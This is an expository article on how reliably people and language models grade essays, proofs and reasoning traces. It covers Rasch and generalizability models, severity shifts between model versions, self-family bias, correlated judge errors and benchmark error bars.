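Both people and models that grade reasoning traces can be too severe, drift in their standards or be swayed by a halo effect, and most of the same remedies apply. For example, if a team grades an old model's traces in March and a new model's in June, graders who have become more lenient could make the new model look better than it is. Mixing the traces together and hiding which model wrote each one would prevent that. The example of Ann and Ben also applies, because a strong model may produce few flawed traces on a given set of questions. To learn whether its graders can agree about flaws, a team should add more flawed traces to the test sample and report how often the graders agreed on those.

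Length is a bigger problem with reasoning traces than with student essays, because a trace may run to many pages and one bad step can ruin it. Overlooked errors caused most of the disagreements between the olympiad judges described earlier. A clearer rubric does little for a grader who has lost concentration. A second grader helps more, but both may miss the same error.

Graders of specialist content can't ignore accuracy, as AAC&U's solution requires, because whether a step follows often depends on facts about the subject. Knowing the subject may not be enough, either. Possin argues that faculty from other fields are often poor judges of critical thinking in general, and Sergeeva and Sergeeva, in *THE GOAL* (2025), raise a similar doubt about the people who grade essays with rubrics. Few people are experts in both the subject and critical thinking, so having two of them read every trace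 is expensive.

Fluent writing makes errors harder to spot. In student work, muddled reasoning often comes with muddled prose, so a grader swayed by style may still put the essays in roughly the right order. Language models can write smoothly whether or not their reasoning is sound. The clinic trace, with its four short, true sentences, reads better than the sounder answer, which begins "Wait" and includes a check of its own reasoning. Both would make good anchor papers, because a grader who prefers the clinic trace needs more training before grading real traces.

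## How do language models behave as graders?

Researchers who check language models as graders usually report how well the models' scores correlate with human scores. As the example of Ann and Ben showed, correlation doesn't measure how severely a grader scores. Testing specialists developed better tools for checking human graders decades ago.

### The many-facet Rasch model

If all graders score the same work, their averages show who is harsher. But suppose Ann grades 50 memos, Ben grades 50 others, and Ben's average is lower. Ben may be harsher, or his memos may have been worse. The many-facet Rasch model separates these explanations by estimating each memo's quality, each grader's severity and each rubric dimension's difficulty together, using the values that best fit all the scores. This requires some overlap, such as a few memos that both Ann and Ben graded.

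Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use this version:

*log (P(c + 1) ÷ P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c)*

- **P(c)** is the probability that the grader gives score c, and **P(c + 1)** is the probability of the next score up.
- **θ** (theta) is the quality of the work.
- **ρ** (rho) is the severity of the grader.
- **δ** (delta) is the difficulty of the dimension, meaning how hard it is to get high marks for, say, use of evidence.
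- **τ(c)** (tau) is the threshold between c and c + 1, meaning how hard that step up the scale is in general.

Suppose a memo has a quality of 1.5, the grader's severity is 0.5, the difficulty of the evidence dimension is 0.4, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.6. The right-hand side is then 0, so the grader is as likely to give a 4 as a 3. If the grader's severity is −0.5 instead, the right-hand side is 1, and a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3.

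The model assumes that a severe grader is equally severe on good and bad work. Cho would violate that assumption because she kept her scores close to the middle.

### Twelve models grade 2,377 essays

In August 2026, Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* applied this method to 12 language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team. The study was pre-registered, meaning Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. The models graded 977 Brazilian practice essays for the ENEM, a national secondary school exam with a maximum score of 1,000, and all but one also graded 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection. Each model scored each essay three times. Including extra checks, the study took 110,571 scoring calls and cost about $460.

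The table shows six of the 12 models on the Brazilian essays.

| Grader | Average gap from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 |

The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, but all 12 correlations with human scores fell between .47 and .56. Someone who picked the grader with the highest correlation would have chosen Opus 4.6, which scored essays 147 points lower than people did.

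Two trained people had graded each of the English essays, so the models can be compared with them. On each of the four sets of essays, the two people's averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33%, depending on the set. That gap will naturally be wider among 11 models than between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

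Severity also changed with every new version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave scores 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams would see its pupils' writing appear to get much worse. Scores rose by 125 points from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite, and fell by 71 points from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick and by 19 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

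Weighted kappa moved in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay level through these changes and that schools tracking it would therefore notice nothing. From Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, weighted kappa fell from .36 to .25 while the correlation with human scores rose slightly, from .51 to .53, so a school that tracked only the correlation might have welcomed the new version.

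Sunkavalli also predicted that correcting for severity would change how the models ranked by agreement with people, but the changes were no larger than chance would produce.

The models scored consistently but not accurately. For nine of the 12, a single scoring was enough to reach a reliability of .80, measured against the model's own repeated scores, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English sets, even the best model's error was larger than the typical difference between the two trained people's scores. Averaging many scores from Sonnet 4.6 gives a very stable result that is about 189 points too low.

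When Sunkavalli had language models grade the same English essays on the same traits as trained people, the people generally showed more halo, meaning that their separate scores for an essay rose and fell together more than the models' did. An earlier comparison in the study had seemed to show the opposite, but it used Brazilian essays for the models and English ones for the people. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, and treats the question as open.

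### Which remedies worked?

The most obvious remedy is to have people score a sample of anchor essays, measure the average difference between the model's scores and theirs, and adjust the model's other scores by that amount. Without correction, the models' typical error on the Brazilian essays was 191 points. It dropped to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. So a small sample gives nearly all the improvement this method can provide, but most of the error remains because the difference between a model's scores and people's also varies from essay to essay.

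With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human scores. Correcting it with 100 anchor essays cut these wrongful failures to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16% of the essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 models should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

A fixed correction also can't help if severity depends on the quality of the essay. The models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above their human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because an essay that got an unluckily low human score is more likely to land in the weakest fifth, where any other grader will look generous. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human grader's scores and compared the models' scores with the other's. The pattern held on two of the four essay sets,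 disappeared on one and reversed on the last.

Two other remedies did well. Scoring each dimension in a separate call roughly halved the halo among the six cheapest models, from a median of .31 to .16, but it takes five calls instead of one. Rescoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would have caught four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Catching the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

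Sunkavalli tested these remedies after the main study, without pre-registering them. Another weakness is that the human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who the graders were or how many worked on each essay. Some of the remaining 160 points of error may therefore come from the human graders. However, the 219-point gap between models doesn't depend on the human scores, and every model graded every set of English essays more harshly than the trained human graders did.

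The models could write only a very short reply, so they had no room to reason before scoring. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, their order from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese but not in English. The study included no models from OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5 by the time the study appeared. Newer models may be more accurate, but a user can't assume they are as severe as the models they replace, since none of the five newer versions in the study had the same severity as its predecessor.

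### Do people and models find the same work hard to judge?

Cong and colleagues used the Rasch model to find summaries that were hard to judge. Eight people and 17 small open language models had rated 1,600 summaries of news articles on four dimensions. Cong and colleagues fitted the Rasch model separately to the people's ratings and the language models' ratings. They counted a summary as hard to judge if its ratings were far from what its quality and the graders' severity would predict.

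The two groups agreed moderately about quality, with a correlation of .37. The rank correlation between the three human experts and the seven larger models was .69. But the two groups hardly agreed about which summaries were hard to judge on a given dimension, with a rank correlation of .09. Noise probably explains some of this disagreement, because eight ratings give only a rough idea of how hard a summary is to judge.

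For consistency, meaning whether the article supports the summary's claims, 75% of the cases counted as hard for the models and 51% for the people. For coherence, meaning how well the summary fits together, the figures were 35% and 57%. Checking whether a step in a reasoning trace follows is more like judging consistency than judging coherence. The largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so leading models might do much better.

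People who check a model grader's work often concentrate on the cases that look difficult to them. On this evidence, they should also check some that look easy.

### Grading critical thinking and arguments

In the study of pupils' essays described earlier, Peczuh and colleagues also had models score the six critical thinking subskills. GPT-5's agreement with the human scores had an alpha of .49 when it had only the rubric, and .54 when it also saw three scored examples for each level. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached .61 after training on some of the essays, just above the .6 that the team required of its human graders.

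The results for individual skills varied widely around that average. The trained model's alpha was .74 on combining several sources, where grading most essays took little more than counting their citations. On evaluating evidence, it matched 77% of the human scores exactly, but its alpha was only .23. The human graders had mostly given the middle level, and the model learned to give it to nearly every essay. When the researchers left a skill out of the training, alpha averaged .42, lower than GPT-5's without training.

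In September 2026, the education technology organisation Learning Commons released a grader for essays by pupils in grades 8 to 10. Its rubric draws on the same project as Peczuh and colleagues', but the grader also receives the passages the pupils read, so it can check their facts against the sources. Learning Commons promises in its *Introduction* to the graders to report how well human experts agree alongside the model's results.

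The grader uses one specific version of Claude Opus 5. Learning Commons reports that other set-ups, including cheaper models, agreed less well and less consistently. Keeping to one version is sensible given Sunkavalli's results, but the developers will have to recheck the grader whenever they replace the model.

The overall score is the median of up to five ratings, so it can hide serious gaps. An essay rated highly on three skills would get a high overall score even if it had no counterarguments and no good evidence. Learning Commons recommends using the overall score for groups of essays, and the separate ratings, with their quotations from the essay, for teaching individual pupils.

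Models can also grade by comparative judgement, which avoids severity. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open models compare pairs of arguments on the same debate topic. They turned the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength:

*probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)*

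An argument with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. The best grader, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, reached a kappa of .49 with the human choices. Its ranking correlated with the human one at .33 to .48, depending on the measure. The models gave different verdicts on repeat runs in fewer than 8% of cases, so they were more consistent than accurate, as with the essays. But only one crowd worker judged each pair, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed.

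When a model compares two answers, their order can also affect its verdict. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four older open models compare answers in both orders, and the verdict changed in 55% of cases when the order was reversed. Counting those cases as ties removes the effect of order, but it also discards any information those verdicts contained about the answers.

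### Do essay results predict the grading of reasoning?

How severely a model grades essays may not predict how severely it grades mathematical proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had experts and seven models grade more than 1,300 model-written proofs at university level. The experts passed 68% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90%. When Sunkavalli tested the same model on the English essays, its scores averaged 21% of the scale below those of the trained human graders.

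The difference may come from the task. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), language models wrote the essays for a finance exam, and the model grader was again harsher than people, by 5.6 points on average. So model graders aren't always lenient towards model-written text. A severe essay grader may deduct marks for anything short of excellent, while a lenient proof grader may just miss errors.

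Even within mathematics, how harshly the models graded depended on the subject. The scores Llama 4 Maverick gave in combinatorics were .36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, while those DeepSeek-V3 gave in complex analysis were .14 too low. Applying one correction to all of mathematics would make some scores worse.

DeepSeek-V3 seemed to match the experts best overall, because it passed 72% of the proofs. But it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones. These errors partly cancel out:

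*pass rate = (.677 × .877) + (.323 × .396) = .722*

The first part is the share of proofs that were good and passed, and the second is the share that were flawed and passed. The other graders also passed many flawed proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader overall, passed 38% of them, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. A stricter rubric barely changed how well GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, an automatic grader's averages for 170 internal models correlated with the experts' at .87, but a grader could still be this lenient and have a high correlation.

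Unlike a finished proof, a reasoning trace may include false starts and abandoned ideas. When researchers test model graders directly on traces, the results depend mostly on the question the grader is asked. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) asked a model the easiest question, which was whether a trace mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that the problem was unsolvable. The model's kappa with each of two people was .94, almost the same as the .96 between the two people.

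Finer distinctions are harder for language models to grade. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a model labelled behaviours in traces, such as assuming something about a group of people. Its kappa with human labels ranged from .64 to .84 for some behaviours and from .30 to .46 for others. The researchers dropped two labels on which it did even worse.

Language models have had mixed results when judging whether reasoning steps are sound. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a model grader agreed closely with people about which of 2,598 responses contained an unsound step, with an F1 of .94. Its F1 was .97 on whether a response addressed the question. But *Reasoning Jury* (2026), by Amazon researchers, reports that single graders, including leading models, do poorly at finding defects in long traces.

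*C2-Faith* (2026) tested graders on sound reasoning that had been deliberately damaged. Like the step graders described earlier, the graders were much better at detecting that a trace contained a bad step than at locating it. They also overrated traces with missing steps.

Sunkavalli's remedies should still apply. People who assess traces also have an advantage when they use anchors, because they can plant an error in a sound trace, as C2-Faith did, and know exactly what the grading model should find. The anchor set should include different subjects and kinds of error, because a model that is too strict on one subject or kind of error may be too lenient on another.

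### Does a grader favour its own family?

Language models from the same developer often form a family, with similar training and behaviour. If a Qwen model prefers Qwen's answers, that may be favouritism, or Qwen's answers may be better. To separate these explanations, Awuni and colleagues had one large model from each of four families compare answers by all four, for a total of 9,312 judgements. The table shows two of the families. Support is the share of comparisons an answer wins, with ties counting as half.

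| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Own grader's support for this family | .620 | .497 |
| Own grader's average support for the other families | .460 | .501 |
| **Apparent favouritism** | **+.160** | **−.004** |
| Other graders' average support for this family | .544 | .421 |
| **Corrected favouritism** | **+.076** | **+.076** |

Graders from all four model families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. These figures come from comparing the support that different graders gave the same family. By this measure, Qwen's and Yi's graders were equally biased. Comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others makes Qwen's grader look heavily biased and Yi's look fair, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's were the weakest.

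Familiarity may be part of the reason. Text from a grader's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per token, as other text. Accounting for predictability in the researchers' statistical model reduced the favouritism by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability is the cause.

Other studies disagree about how common favouritism is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that graders ranked medical answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other graders did. Seven of eight graders still favoured their own answers after the researchers removed the rubric. But Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favouritism in the grading of proofs, perhaps because proofs leave less room for taste than medical advice does. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found no detectable favouritism in any of three model families.

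Language models also grade work differently depending on who they are told wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list, which had no writing style to recognise. Without labels, they didn't favour their own selections. Labelling a selection as the grader's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the author's name is worthwhile, though a grader may still recognise the author by style.

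Evaluators can measure favouritism as well as severity by adding a term to the statistical model for each pairing of grader and author. *Skewed Score* (2025) demonstrates this with simulated scores. The method needs graders from at least two model families, because with only one, evaluators can't tell whether a high score reflects favouritism or good work.

### Why adding graders helps less than it should

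An impartial grader can still make the same mistakes as the author. If a model would compare raw counts when answering the clinic question itself, it will probably pass step 3, no matter who wrote it. Gonzalez and colleagues cite Krumdick and colleagues (2025), who found that model graders do badly on problems they can't solve themselves.

The usual remedy for an unreliable grader is to add more graders and take a majority vote. Suppose each grader misses 20% of flawed traces. If the graders err independently, a vote of three misses about 10%, and a vote of nine misses about 2%. But if all nine miss the same 20%, the vote also misses 20%, the same as a single grader.

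Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how close real models come to that second case. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Kohli worked out how many independent graders the panel was worth:

*effective graders = number of graders ÷ (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation between their errors)*

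With an average correlation of .391, the nine graders were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18, independent graders. Because the denominator grows with the number of graders, even a thousand models with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

The nine-model panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and its accuracy if errors were independent, on any set Kohli tried.

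Kohli counted the majority view among the 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Human annotators' errors on the same items also overlapped, but less, and Kohli's figure for them was 5.79. The task was also much simpler than grading a trace. Still, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem when models compared whole responses. Ten graders were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed didn't get rid of the shared errors.

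Choosing graders from different model families helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data, found an average error correlation of .53 within families and .34 between them. By Kohli's formula, two graders from one family would be equivalent to 1.31 independent graders, and two from different families to 1.49. The whole panel of 21 set-ups was equivalent to only about 2.6, though it outperformed each of its members.

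A panel may also do better if its members discuss the work. Reasoning Jury has several open models exchange views under a moderator before settling on a verdict. It found more reasoning defects than leading single models did, at 8% to 16% of the cost. Discussion may have an advantage over voting because a grader that notices the mistake in step 3 can point it out to the others instead of being outvoted.

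But neither discussion nor averaging will correct an error or bias that every member of a panel shares. If Sunkavalli's 11 models had graded the English essays as a panel, their average score would still have been lower than the trained people's by about 19% of the scale. A human expert or a formal checker is more likely than another model to make different mistakes. If an expert's mistakes were unrelated to a model's, the pair would count as two independent graders, nearly as many as Kohli got from nine models.

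## How many tasks, graders and repeat runs does a dependable score need?

Adding graders can remove only the errors that come from graders. If nine people agree that a student's memo about a bus route is poor, the student may still be a good reasoner who knows nothing about buses or had a headache that day. Asking the student for a second memo on another subject might reveal this, but having a tenth person grade the first memo would not.

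Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each source of error matters, so that test makers know where to spend their money. It starts with a trial in which every student does every task and every grader scores every answer. A statistician then divides the variance of the scores into parts:

- **σ²p** is the variance between people's long-run averages, over all the tasks and graders the tester would accept. This is the part the tester wants.
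- **σ²pt** comes from people being good at different tasks. One student writes a better memo about buses, another about parks.
- **σ²pr** comes from graders preferring different people. Ann likes blunt writers and Ben likes cautious ones.
- **σ²ptr,e** is whatever is left, including a grader's lapses of attention.

If the real test will have n_t tasks and n_r graders, its reliability for ranking people is:

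*σ²p ÷ (σ²p + σ²pt/n_t + σ²pr/n_r + σ²ptr,e/(n_t·n_r))*

Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator, and adding graders shrinks the third and fourth. Grader severity is not in the denominator because a harsh grader who scores everybody lowers all the scores equally, without changing their order.

With a pass mark, people who deserve to pass can fail because of a harsh grader or a hard task. The formula for pass marks therefore adds three more error terms to the denominator: σ²t/n_t for task difficulty, σ²r/n_r for grader severity, and σ²tr/(n_t·n_r) for graders who are harsh on particular tasks.

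In an invented example, the four parts in the list have variances of .30, .40, .02 and .28. For the pass mark, we add .05 for task difficulty, .002 for severity and .01 for the last source.

| Tasks | Graders | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for a pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | .30 | .28 |
| 1 | 4 | .39 | .36 |
| 4 | 1 | .61 | .59 |
| 8 | 1 | .74 | .72 |
| 8 | 2 | .79 | .78 |

For the same amount of grading, having one grader read four memos from each student gives much more reliable scores than having four graders read one memo. Even with unlimited graders, the reliability of a one-task test couldn't exceed .30/.70, or .43. The drawback is that each student has to write four memos instead of one.

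### How many tasks do people need?

The invented numbers resemble real ones. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed hands-on tests taken by schoolchildren and by American servicemen. Children investigated which paper towel soaks up the most water, for example, and marines set up a helicopter landing zone. The second column below gives the share of total variance that came from different people being good at different tasks.

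| Test | Person-by-task share | Reliability for ranking, one task and one grader | Tasks needed for about .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 82% | .15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 49% | .21 | 15 |
| California science programme | 48% | .32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 60% | .19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 55% | .12 | 35 |

The graders contributed almost nothing to the error in any of the five, so Shavelson and colleagues suggest that one well-trained grader may be enough. They also reject the explanation that results were inconsistent because the tasks were too varied, because children's results were inconsistent even across six versions of one electrical puzzle.

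*Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics* (Linn, Burton and colleagues, 1995) estimated that a student might have to do as many as 9 to 17 long tasks for a dependable score, at one to three hours each, which is more time than most schools could spare.

Scores for whole schools also need several tasks. For the California test, Shavelson and colleagues calculated that ranking schools with a reliability of .80 would take 100 students per school doing five tasks each. Judging a school's level without comparing it to other schools would take 12 tasks, because the difficulty of the chosen tasks then counts as error.

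Graders can disagree more about a critical thinking essay than about a circuit or a landing zone. *Performance Assessment of Critical Thinking* reports a reliability of .74 when two trained graders scored students' responses on 23 rubric items, and .84 with four. From these figures, the estimated reliability for one grader is a little under .6, which means roughly 40% of the variance in a single grader's totals was error.

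The large improvement from adding two graders is consistent with the lesson about tasks. The 23 items all describe the same response, so the calculation counts a student's luck with the topic as ability. The same article says that high reliability requires more than one task, partly because students differ in how well they know a topic and how much they care about it.

### A shortcut for adding tasks

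When a test maker publishes only one reliability figure, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates what *k* comparable tasks would achieve:

*reliability of k tasks = (k × reliability of one task) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × reliability of one task)*

The hour-long written task of the CLA+ has a published reliability of .43. Using four such tasks would raise the reliability to about .75 (1.72/2.29), and reaching .80 would take six tasks and most of a working day. If the .43 doesn't account for how much a student's score depends on the topic they happen to get, even six tasks would be too few.

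The formula assumes that all the error shrinks as tasks are added. In the invented example it predicts .77 for eight tasks, but the table shows .74, because one grader's preferences affect all eight scores. Giving each memo to a different grader would raise the reliability to .77 without any extra grading.

Some of the apparent difference between tasks may be a difference between days. Shavelson and colleagues had 26 students do two science tasks in May and again in October. Only 32% of the variance came from students being consistently better at one task than the other, while 59% came from students doing well on one task in May and the other in October. The same researchers later acknowledged in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* that most studies can't separate the two effects, because students usually do each task only once.

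### When the test taker is a language model

A model can do the same task a hundred times without remembering the earlier attempts, so evaluators can tell whether a low score comes from the task or from chance variation between attempts. They can also give it hundreds of tasks in an afternoon. Performance testing was impractical in schools because it needed so many tasks, but models can complete that many easily, so something other than the number of tasks limits the reliability of their scores.

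Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, tested 42 systems, made by giving each of 14 models three different sets of instructions. Nine model graders scored the systems' answers to open-ended requests from 0 to 5, grading each answer three times, for about 350,000 judgements in all. Three of the four question sets came from well-known benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2), and Anand built the fourth from questions that had separated a few models well in a trial.

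With one grader and unlimited questions, every error in the ranking formula disappears except σ²pr, so reliability can't exceed:

*σ²p ÷ (σ²p + σ²pr)*

In the invented example this ceiling is .30/.32, or .94, which would rarely be a problem. On MT-Bench it was .60. Anand's nine graders included an old model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate, so the table also gives results for the six current models alone.

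| Question set | Ceiling, nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders | Current graders needed for .80 with 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | .60 | just under .80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | .71 | .83 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | .79 | .92 | 1 |
| Anand's own set | .75 | .93 | 1 |

An evaluator with one grader cannot reach a reliability of .80 on MT-Bench by adding questions. The same formula led to the opposite conclusion for school assessments. Evaluators can now easily use many questions, so the remaining error comes from graders disagreeing about which system is better.

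Replacing the model graders with people wouldn't help. In an older collection of graded news summaries, Anand found that people disagreed more than models about which system was better. Relative to the real differences between systems, the disagreement was .07 to .13 for model graders, .34 for experts and .67 for crowd workers.

Changing the grading instructions can make scores much more dependable. When the graders used MT-Bench's own instructions, with a ten-point scale and some reference answers, the ceiling rose from .62 to .80 on matched material, and the number of graders needed to reach .80 fell from 18 to 3. Asking graders which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to .99, although that figure comes from only 11 systems. Comparison also brought back the order effect described earlier, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

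Pass marks are a harder problem than rankings because severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models in Sunkavalli's audit as among trained people, which makes its variance 64 to 225 times as large. Multiplying the invented severity variance of .002 by those numbers lowers the reliability of eight tasks and one grader from .72 to between .56 and .35 for a pass mark, but leaves it at .74 for ranking. A developer who releases a model only if it scores above 4 out of 5 needs reliability for a pass mark, while a leaderboard gives evidence about reliability for ranking.

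### What do prompts and repeat runs add?

A repeat run can mean that the model answers the question again or that the grader scores the same answer again. Both cost little, but neither can replace a new question. In the invented example, suppose .15 of the .40 for tasks comes from chance variation between attempts. Five attempts at one task would reduce that .15 to .03. Even if they also removed four fifths of the leftover error, reliability would reach only .46, compared with .66 for five different tasks.

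Regrading has the same weakness, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows with simulated scores. Scores from one model grader with one prompt (the instructions it receives) were almost perfectly consistent across repeat runs, at .91 to .94. When other prompts and graders were counted as alternatives, reliability was .74, and grading everything five times raised it only to .78. Four gradings spread over two prompts and two models gave .88. Kishore chose the variances that produced these numbers, so they illustrate the arithmetic but aren't evidence about real graders.

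Real graders show a similar pattern. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay grading, repeat runs accounted for 7.8% of the variance in scores, differences in graders' severity for 16.7%, and their disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, accounted for between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the grader. Setting it to zero made graders' scores more consistent between runs but hardly changed their severity.

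Repeat runs can also fail unnoticed, making graders look more consistent than they are. Anand found that 99.8% of the regradings were at first exact copies of the earlier replies, because the service supplying the models had stored them.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, worked out what makes an average benchmark score uncertain. In one example, three model graders judged 141 responses in a safety benchmark as safe or unsafe. The choice of graders accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself and repeat runs each accounted for less than half a percent, partly because Messing had averaged over several prompts and runs.

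Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, by 49%, but would take nine times as many gradings. Going up to five prompts and eight runs would cut it by only another 5% and take 120 times the original number of gradings.

The results were very different for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no graders because it has an answer key. The choice of questions made up about 80% of the uncertainty and the prompts 2.7%. But Messing had left out a fifth prompt that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off as a result. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. Wording therefore matters little only if all the prompts give equivalent instructions. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which compared three prompting strategies, also reports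 that prompts contributed little variance relative to other sources.

Many published error bars account only for variation between repeat runs. The margins on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line work, come from rerunning the same 89 tasks. By those margins, 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other were clearly different. None were clearly different when Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to the computer.

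Anand calculated how to divide a fixed number of gradings per system among questions, graders and runs to get the smallest error on MT-Bench. With 120 gradings, the best split was 30 questions, four graders and one run. With 1,080, it was 108 questions, ten graders and one run. A few repeat runs in a pilot study help measure how noisy the grader is, but after that the gradings are better used on more questions and graders.

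### Nearly equal models

Reliability, like the intraclass correlation, falls when there is little real variation to measure. Nearly all of the 26 science students who took their tests twice had scored high, which helped lower the reliability of a single task to .04.

The leading language models are in the same position. If the variance between test takers in the invented example falls from .30 to .03 while all the errors stay the same, the reliability of a score from eight tasks and one grader falls from .74 to .22. With one grader, adding more tasks can't raise the reliability above .03/.05, or .60.

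When Anand kept only ten of the strongest current models, real differences between systems made up 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench, 1.9% on the specially built question set and 15.7% on Arena-Hard. A single grader had a 45% to 49% chance of putting two neighbours in the top ten in the wrong order, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Too few models

Schools can try out a test on hundreds of students, but an evaluator may have only five or ten models worth comparing, too few to estimate the variance between models precisely. Even if the evaluator knew five models' true scores exactly, and the models were a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the variance would run from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. With 42 models, it would run from about two thirds to 1.6 times the estimate.

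Anand's 42 systems are 14 models, each run with three different sets of instructions. Treating the 14 models as the test takers lowers MT-Bench's ceiling with all nine graders from .60 to .40.

Reliability inherits this uncertainty, because the variance between test takers is in both halves of the formula. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference between two systems that a test can detect:

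*smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)*

Here the error variance is the sum of the error terms in the ranking formula. In the invented example, it is .105 for eight tasks and one grader, which gives a smallest detectable difference of .90 points. The typical spread of ability in that example is .55 points, so a test with a respectable reliability of .74 still can't distinguish most pairs of people. The smallest detectable difference doesn't depend on how much the test takers differ, so calculating it doesn't require a good estimate of that spread.

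On MT-Bench, converted to a scale from 0 to 5, the smallest detectable difference with one grader was .63 points for 30 questions and .54 for the full 80. Anand found 17 papers that reported an improvement on MT-Bench, with a median of .17 points. All 17 improvements were too small to detect. Some may well be real, but a different grader could easily have reversed the order of the two systems.

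## Can reasoning be graded when nobody knows the right answer?

A grader can't look up the right answer when reading an argument about free will or which bus route a town should fund. But researchers can test graders on arguments about questions with known answers, without telling them which answers are right.

Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) ran such a check in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*. They collected 279 written rationales from teams of up to 21 people working on 17 problems. Some problems came from the Cornell critical thinking test and from admissions exams. Others asked where someone had taken a photo or how many sweets were in a jar. Graders saw a problem with two teams' rationales and picked the team that had justified its answer better.

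When one team's answer was more accurate than the other's, 218 untrained crowd workers picked that team 62.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six experts who had all taught and graded logic picked it 74.4% of the time, but they judged only the nine problems closest to their expertise. On those nine, using a slightly different calculation, the experts scored 76% and the crowd workers 66%.

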